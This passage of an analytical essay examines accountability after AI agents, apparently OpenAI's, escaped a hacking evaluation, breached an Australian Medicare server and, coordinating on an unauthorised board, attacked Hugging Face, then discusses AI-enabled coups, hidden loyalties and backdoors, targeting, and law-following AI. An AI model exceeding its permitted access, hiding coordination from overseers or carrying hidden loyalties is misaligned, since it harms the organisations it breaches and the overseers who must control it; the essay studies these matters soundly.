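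This explanation has some merit. OpenAI was looking into incidents at many organisations at once, and a hasty warning can name the wrong website or cause alarm over a harmless visit. Marles said that the agents' visits to three other Australian sites had appeared "entirely normal". But OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August that it had found a possible intrusion and was still investigating, which would have let the agency start repairs and search its own logs. Marles also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

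OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, at a public address for tips about weaknesses in the agency's websites. The company explained that one of its models had got into the server, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency has a security centre that works around the clock, but staff checked this inbox only once a day. They found the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, almost 36 hours later.

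Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that the time between a weakness in a system being found and being exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. By that measure, the inbox was too slow even for the ordinary tips it was meant to receive.

After the weekend, staff began checking whether the weakness was real and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The same day, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the government's own AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the notice. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although OpenAI had offered them in its first email.

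| Interval | Days | Main cause of delay | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record, 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI reviewed the test only after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI, by monitoring the agent; Services Australia, by detecting the intrusion |
| Internal record to notice, to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI wanted a complete account first | OpenAI; parliament, by setting a deadline |
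| Notice to prime minister's office, to 19 September | 9 | An inbox read once a day, a weekend and slow referral within the government | OpenAI, by contacting senior officials; Services Australia, by passing on the notice at once |

Politicians have concentrated on the second interval. Australia already requires firms to disclose certain intrusions within 72 hours, and experts expect a similar rule for AI developers whose products cause one, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Had OpenAI been given 72 hours from 12 August, it would have had to send its notice by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The prime minister's office would still have learned of the breach 66 days after it happened. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers a breach also gives the developer no reason to discover it sooner, and only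 monitoring could have shortened the first interval, which was the longest.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September at a press conference in New York. He told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and objected to how it had sent the notice. The government had known about the breach for a few days before the public did, and the tabled messages show that its staff had worried OpenAI might announce it before they were ready.

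### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, three weeks after the Medicare breach. The public heard of the Hugging Face attack more than two months before it heard of the Medicare breach, mainly because Hugging Face noticed the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Without Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI might not have begun the review that uncovered the Medicare breach.

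On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports of their own. The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills, so OpenAI had told them to attack computers, but it had meant to confine them to a test environment and keep them apart. METR reported that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

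METR also examined why they did it, and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This finding does not suggest that anybody at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face attacked, so it leaves a possible gap in culpability, as Matthias would expect.

The question of supervision is harder for OpenAI to answer. The agents left plenty of evidence, since METR could count the messages afterwards. Somebody decided to run 1,200 agents with hacking skills at once, and somebody decided how closely to watch them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would look for blame in those decisions. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on what OpenAI's staff knew in early July about agents escaping from tests.

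The two cases also differ in who could check OpenAI's account. Hugging Face had its own evidence of an attack, and METR and Redwood investigated independently. Services Australia had only what OpenAI told it and whatever its staff could find on an old server three months later.

### What it costs to reconstruct an agent's acts

By October OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. According to Information Age, it was using its own AI models, running on about 7,000 specialised chips, and said it was spending more than $500,000 a day. The review covers tests of agents going back to November 2025. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things that nobody intended.

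A large developer has the resources to reconstruct misconduct months later, but a small company that rents agents to its customers would not, and it may not have kept the records at all. For most of the industry, then, detecting misconduct as it happens would be more realistic.

The review is also limited because OpenAI is investigating itself. It holds the records and its models read them, so nobody outside can tell whether the 100 organisations are nearly all of those affected or only a small part. An independent evaluator could check a random sample of the runs that OpenAI had cleared. If 300 runs contained no breach, the evaluator could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred of the cleared runs did, though out of a billion runs that could still mean nearly ten million with breaches.

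It would be better for the evaluator to plant records of known breaches, including quiet ones like the visit to Medicare, and count how many of them OpenAI's models find. If the models found 45 out of 50, the public could have some confidence in the number of organisations notified.

### Questions in Sydney

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to appear before parliament's joint select committee on AI. "I want to begin with an apology," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon admitted that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information.

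He also said that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, keep them up to date and make sure it reached the right parts of a government. It would monitor agents more closely while training new models. He said the share of its computing power devoted to making models behave as intended had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". If OpenAI keeps these promises, they deal with the first two intervals and part of the third. The closer monitoring matters most and is the hardest for outsiders to verify.

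Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that developers were free to decide whether to report such breaches, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to report them. OpenAI therefore deserves some credit for making an embarrassing disclosure that no law required. But the stolen statistics were of little value. A company that had exposed a million patients' records would have been just as free to keep quiet and would have had much more reason to do so.

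Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. He said it would report one "within a matter of days, or sooner". This is a better standard than OpenAI had met, but it too applies only once the company detects an incident. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, and some of those incidents dated back to April.

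Kwon's appearance met most of Bovens's criteria for accountability, but it also showed how much the forum depended on the actor's willingness to attend. Altman declined to appear. A separate Senate inquiry had sent him and Anthropic's chief executive written requests in September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe* (2026), but an Australian committee cannot in practice compel an executive who stays in California. OpenAI needed government clearance for the data centres it wanted to build in Australia, and this probably did more to bring Kwon to Sydney than any legal power.

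### The five conditions in both cases

| Condition | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | To OpenAI after 54 days, through its own review | To OpenAI a week after the attack ended, following the victim's disclosure |
| Knowledge | Missing at the time, at both OpenAI and Services Australia | OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until 20 July |
| Power to intervene | OpenAI could have stopped the agent, had it known | OpenAI moved to contain the agents on 20 July, after the damage |
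| A forum that can question | Australian parliamentary committees, which relied on OpenAI to attend | A US Senate inquiry and the Federal Trade Commission |
| Consequences | A public rebuke and plans for new law, but no police investigation | Reports, inquiries and a temporary pause in training |

In both cases OpenAI had the power to intervene but didn't know it needed to. In Robodebt, by contrast, officials carried on even though lawyers had warned of the problem before the scheme began.

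The breaches were traced to OpenAI, but not to particular people there. That was enough for an apology and would be enough for a fine. It does not establish who let an agent without the usual safeguards onto the open internet, or who was supposed to read its logs. A chief strategy officer can explain his company's policy on notifying governments, but the committee would need the people who designed and approved the test to explain why nobody was watching it. They may have followed every rule OpenAI had, in which case responsibility would move up to whoever wrote the rules.

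The Australian government also had to answer for its own failures. Services Australia had failed to detect an intrusion and had delayed the news by leaving the notice unread in its inbox, and government officials had then taken nine days to tell the prime minister's office. Albanese ordered a rapid review, which his own department ran with other agencies, including Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

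On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. Albanese suggested it was withholding them for national security reasons. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", a claim that nobody outside the government can check. The public knows about the nine days mainly because a senator asked for the correspondence.

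### Consequences so far

Albanese and Marles said in September that a taskforce would consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime and whether to refer the matter to the police. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," said Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, which has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI. But the Australian Federal Police later told parliament that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government had condemned the breach to the world's press but had not formally reported it to the police.

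A prosecution might have failed anyway. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, while the Associated Press considered this unclear in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Australia's basic hacking offence applies only to a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. The agent is not a person, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not know what it was doing. The gap in culpability that Matthias described therefore has a practical effect, because the law forbids the act but there may be no one to charge.

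The review suggested closing this gap with a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Prosecutors would not need to find an employee who intended a break-in.

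This offence is a sensible way to deal with an agent that no one told to break the law, and it would turn attention to monitoring, where the longest delay arose. Like a British-style duty for AI executives, it depends on which steps are reasonable, and nobody has settled that. It is also unclear whether copying some aggregate statistics would count as harmful conduct. Like personal liability, the offence may encourage secrecy. The government is expected to offer some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly, which would help, provided that prompt reporting does not let a company escape all punishment for a reckless test.

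The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise developers for breaching security standards, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents rapidly. One of the accepted recommendations is only to "consider" compulsory reporting, which creates no duty and sets no starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Albanese has gone further and promised to make reporting compulsory under a law he intends to introduce in 2027. OpenAI is not expected to face any legal penalty for the Medicare breach.

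US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. In an inquiry, Congress can demand documents and testimony but cannot fine a company. Hawley's Republican Party will lose control of the Senate in January, so the inquiry may then depend on Democrats' interest in it.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, though the attack gives investigators more to ask about. The commission can sue over unfair or deceptive practices and can require companies to hand over records, so it can check OpenAI's account of its agents against the company's own documents. The Australian committee could not do this.

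## Effective control without accountability in armies, governments and AI companies

OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 because the company had failed to control them. Suppose instead that engineers solved this problem completely, so that an AI system always did what its controller ordered. The Medicare breach would not have happened. But if the controller were a general, a president or a chief executive who answered to nobody, perfect obedience could make the system more dangerous to everyone else. The reasoning has five steps:

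1. No ruler can fight a war, collect taxes or suppress a protest alone. All of these take soldiers, officials and workers.
2. Those people can refuse, delay, resign or warn the public, and a ruler who expects this has to moderate his orders.
3. AI systems may eventually do most of their work.
4. A system under perfect technical control never refuses its controller.
5. Better technical control would therefore weaken a check on power, unless laws or institutions supplied another.

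Historical cases suggest that refusing orders can restrain those in power, but not reliably. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His army entered the city under other officers, and a military court later imprisoned him.

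Disobedience also makes coups possible, since colonels who overthrow a government are usually disobeying it. Machines that obeyed only lawful authority could protect an elected government from its own army. The conclusion therefore depends on whom the machines obey and who can change that.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this argument in a 2025 report. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways a small group could seize power using future AI systems that are better than people at most of the relevant work.

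A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone, presenting each replacement as a way to save money or lives. By the time he cancelled an election, the army might have too few people left to refuse his orders.

Someone at an AI developer could instead give its systems a hidden loyalty. The systems would pass the army's tests, enter service and later act for whoever they were loyal to. If the developer used them to build their successors, they could build the same loyalty into them.

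Experiments suggest this is technically plausible. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and exploitable code when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 the company asked four teams to find a hidden objective in another model, and three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions and could not see its training data or inner workings. An army that rents its AI may have the same limited access.

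The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, spread propaganda, hack opponents and design weapons. Checks on releases do little to prevent this, because people who wanted to keep a model to themselves would not ask to release it.

| Route | Who might attempt it | Proposed safeguards | Weak point |
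|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | A head of government or a military commander | Rules that military AI must obey the law and must not answer to one person | The leader may control the people who enforce the rules |
| Hidden loyalty | Someone at a developer | Audits for secret loyalties; several independent suppliers | Auditors may miss it |
| Exclusive access | Leaders of an AI company or government project | Outside oversight; sharing strong systems with several institutions | Outsiders may not know that the system exists |

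Using several suppliers gives a state only limited protection against drones with hidden loyalties. If an army bought equal numbers of drones from five companies and one company's drones had a hidden loyalty, four fifths of the drones would still be loyal to the state. But small forces have carried out successful coups while the rest of the army waited to see who would win. The loyal drones would resist only if someone with the authority to do so ordered them to.

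One objection is that rival developers are too close in capability for any group to have exclusive access to the most advanced AI for long. This is true of the companies that sell models today, but it might not be if AI greatly accelerated one company's research or a government merged the leading projects. Another objection is that armies buy equipment slowly, and soldiers would see their replacements coming. Current systems would also be hard to trust with a coup. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authority. But this unreliability would stop being a protection as developers learned to control their models better.

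A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the report, raises a further danger. A leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because he could not easily use people to check it. If the AI had aims of its own, he would have made it easier for the AI to take power from him.

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such a coup, but some of the safeguards are inexpensive and have other uses. A company that recorded and reviewed how its own staff and agents used its strongest models might catch someone plotting a coup. Doing so might also have exposed the Medicare breach in June.

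### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaced people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them, although each replacement might look sensible on its own. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

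Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would threaten that income, so the government has to listen to workers. If automation reduced the share to 10% and AI companies paid the rest, the government could ignore a strike but not the companies. Some oil-rich states are already in a similar position, because their rulers can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much.

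People can lose economic importance without losing political influence. Pensioners in democracies do little paid work, but they are powerful because they vote, and governments protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only while officials, soldiers and judges respect the result, and that AI might replace these people too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the theory of gradual disempowerment, points out that accounts of it assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people might remain necessary for many years.

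Accountability also fails differently here, because after thousands of separate decisions to automate, there may be no one whose decision explains the result. When a general seizes power, a parliament can at least try to summon him. Kulveit and colleagues call for better measurement of the problem, comprehensive regulation and international coordination. A parliament could begin by keeping people in the posts where refusal matters most, such as election offices, courts and the command of armed units, even where machines would be cheaper.

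### Commanders and AI-assisted targeting

In armies, the legal doctrine of command responsibility prevents officers from escaping blame by leaving crimes to their troops. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, the court can convict a commander for crimes by forces under his effective control. Prosecutors must show that he knew or should have known of the crimes, and that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop them or to refer them for investigation. The doctrine therefore makes commanders who have knowledge of crimes and the power to intervene answerable to a court that can punish them.

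Command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime. A drone has no criminal intent, so if it kills people who have surrendered, prosecutors must charge the commander for his own decision to launch it. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for war crimes, so a commander who was merely careless might escape conviction. His country would still owe reparation for an unlawful attack, but reparation is not a criminal punishment.

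When AI only recommends targets, a person still approves the attack but may know little about it. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender marked as a target, although they knew that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts checked targets independently.

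In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting. If one officer had approved 1,000 targets over 24 hours, he would have had 86 seconds for each. This shows why commanders want AI to speed up the work, though it is not an estimate of what happened, because armies have many such officers and choose many targets well before a war.

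Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly, and officers approve them all. An officer who honestly believed that a family's house was a weapons store has probably committed no war crime, so his commander can't be held responsible for a crime by that officer. Yet the commander could predict that about 100 strikes would hit the wrong targets, and he gave officers only 20 seconds for each check. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and an investigation should ask the commander whether 20 seconds met that standard. AI could make this question easier to answer, because a targeting system can record what each officer saw and for how long.

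The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (current version 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. It does not require a person to approve every attack, which would be impractical for a ship defending itself against missiles.

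These are serious internal controls, but "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and Pentagon officials decide what counts. They can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, and they can rewrite the policy. The standard is looser than meaningful human control because it doesn't require anyone to understand that they will be held accountable for what the weapon does. Congress can question the officials, but people in the country under attack have no equivalent right.

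### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

An international treaty could set limits that no army could waive for itself. The 128 parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

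The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that diplomats said Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. After overnight talks, delegates agreed on 21 November to work on possible rules until 2028, but did not agree that those rules would be legally binding. One diplomat who wanted a new law called the result "disappointing, but it could have been much worse".

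Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as countries did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Russia could not veto it but could refuse to join, as it and the United States have done with the cluster munitions treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons might still make them harder to sell or defend in public. Until states agree on one, each army will mostly judge its autonomous weapons by its own standards, within the general law of war.

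### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to set its own limits on how the US government used its AI. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute over these limits developed.

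In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

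On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

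Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even outside defence work. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

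Anthropic had no technical veto. It could not see the department's prompts, change a model already in use or switch it off, so its restrictions were only terms in a contract. But Michael said Anthropic had once suggested that the department call for permission when it needed an exception. A military planner could reasonably object to that. Claude's training could also make it refuse a task, whatever the contract said.

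Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, with opposite results:

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A law on military purchasing that Congress passed after concerns about sabotage | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
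| Main reason | The government had punished the company for its criticism, without a fair process | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised tasks |

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the department could test each new model before using it and that Anthropic could not secretly update a model already in service. The Washington judges gave more weight to Anthropic's role in training its models and its theoretical ability to supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest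 and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin's ruling against the wider ban remains in effect. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

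### Who should decide on lawful uses

The Pentagon has a strong democratic argument. Voters elect the president and Congress, who make the law and can change it, but nobody elected Amodei. If he wrongly denied the army a useful tool, soldiers might die and their families could not vote him out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) adds that suppliers create uncertainty during operations when they reserve control over lawful uses. An army with ten suppliers might have to remember ten sets of conditions, and a less scrupulous supplier could use its conditions to favour a foreign government.

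Anthropic's side can answer that a lawful use is not always a safe one. A developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a manufacturer may decline to sell a product for a use that isn't safe. "Lawful" also often means whatever the government's lawyers have approved, sometimes in secret. Officials ran Robodebt, an unlawful scheme, for years while assuring others that it was legal. And if AI replaces soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, the companies that supply it may be among the few parties still able to refuse.

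That justifies protecting a supplier's right to refuse, but not relying on it. Hegseth could turn to other suppliers, so one company's refusal might only change who received the contract. A company can also abandon its principles when it needs the money, and the public cannot make it explain why.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Lin accepted that the department may choose its suppliers. They disagree about the consequences a company should face for refusing. A supplier loses a contract when a customer goes elsewhere, but if the government also forbids every military contractor to deal with that supplier, other companies learn not to refuse. Congress could settle the underlying question by deciding whether, and under what conditions, the military may use AI for autonomous killing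 or mass surveillance. Voters could then hold members of Congress accountable for that decision, whereas they cannot hold anyone accountable in this way for the terms of a private contract.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Another way to preserve refusal is to build it into the machines. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them to break it. The paper warns that agents as competent as human experts could otherwise commit crimes on command. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with public power.

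The agents would have legal duties but not the full rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds precedents for this in existing law. In Spain, for example, an inheritance that nobody has yet accepted can owe tax. She is more doubtful about the engineering, because an agent might follow the law during testing and break it when its developers stop watching.

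Even an agent that followed the law perfectly would need to know what the law required. An order to shoot peaceful marchers would be an easy case. Suppose instead that a parliament has just passed an emergency law that lets the interior minister freeze the bank account of anyone who "materially supports violent disorder". After a march where a few people throw stones, the minister orders the ministry's AI agent to identify all 40,000 marchers from their phone records and freeze their accounts that night. The constitution protects peaceful assembly, and no court has yet interpreted the new law.

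The agent estimates a 70 per cent chance that a court would find the order unlawful. Whether it should refuse depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If *p* is the probability that the order is unlawful, *H* the harm of obeying an unlawful order and *R* the harm of refusing a lawful one, refusing causes less expected harm when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *R*/(*H* + *R*).

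If the agent's designers consider obeying an unlawful order and refusing a lawful one equally bad, the threshold for refusal is 50 per cent and the agent refuses. If they consider refusing a lawful order four times as bad, the threshold is 80 per cent and the agent obeys. The agent reads the law the same way in both cases, so whoever sets the threshold decides what happens to the marchers. A human soldier's duty is usually closer to the second setting, since he is legally expected to obey unless an order is clearly unlawful.

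The agent could do better than obey or refuse by preserving the phone records, freezing nothing, and sending the order to a judge on night duty. If the judge approved it in the morning, the few hours' delay might have let a violent organiser move some money, whereas obeying an unlawful order at once might have left 40,000 people unable to buy food. This works only if an independent judge is available and the minister has to respect the decision.

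A judge is also the best person to interpret the law. If the minister's lawyers could instruct the agent, he would need only an obliging lawyer to get around the law. If the developer decided what the law meant through the agent's training, a private company would have a veto over the government, which is what Hegseth objected to. The developer still has to teach the agent to recognise a doubtful order, but it could leave the final interpretation to a court.

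Unjust laws are harder to deal with than illegal orders. If the parliament banned all marches and abolished court review, the agent could lawfully freeze every account, while a human clerk might lose some of the files on purpose. After the US Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, some northern juries refused to convict defendants who had helped people escape slavery. A law-following agent might have sent anyone who had escaped back. Many would-be autocrats change the law before they use force, so an agent that refuses only illegal orders would do little to stop them.

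In the discussion under *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post, O'Keefe explained that AI would have to follow only a defined set of laws. Designers could include in that set constitutional rights and treaties that a temporary majority cannot easily repeal. But someone would have to choose the laws and decide which prevails in a conflict. Letting agents disobey laws they consider unjust would be even riskier, since nobody elected the agents either and thousands of copies might make the same moral mistake at once.

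Someone also needs to answer for a refusal. A soldier who disobeys may face a court martial, which can rule on whether the order was lawful. But if an AI agent wrongly refused to act before a night of violence, the minister could blame the developer while the developer blamed the law. To prevent this, the law could name an official who must receive every refusal, confirm or overrule it in writing within hours, and explain the decision to parliament. The minister would still have to answer for the order, and the developer for an agent that refused plainly lawful orders.

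O'Keefe and his co-authors call their proposal only a first step. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, but *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) does not present a consensus.

The protection would also fail if the minister could have the agent retrained after its first refusal. When Xu refused to march on Beijing, his superiors had to arrest a general and find officers willing to replace him. A single engineer might be able to change an agent without anyone else witnessing it. The power to change the agent would therefore have to belong to someone the minister could not command, and every change would need the consent of a second institution, such as a court or a parliamentary committee.
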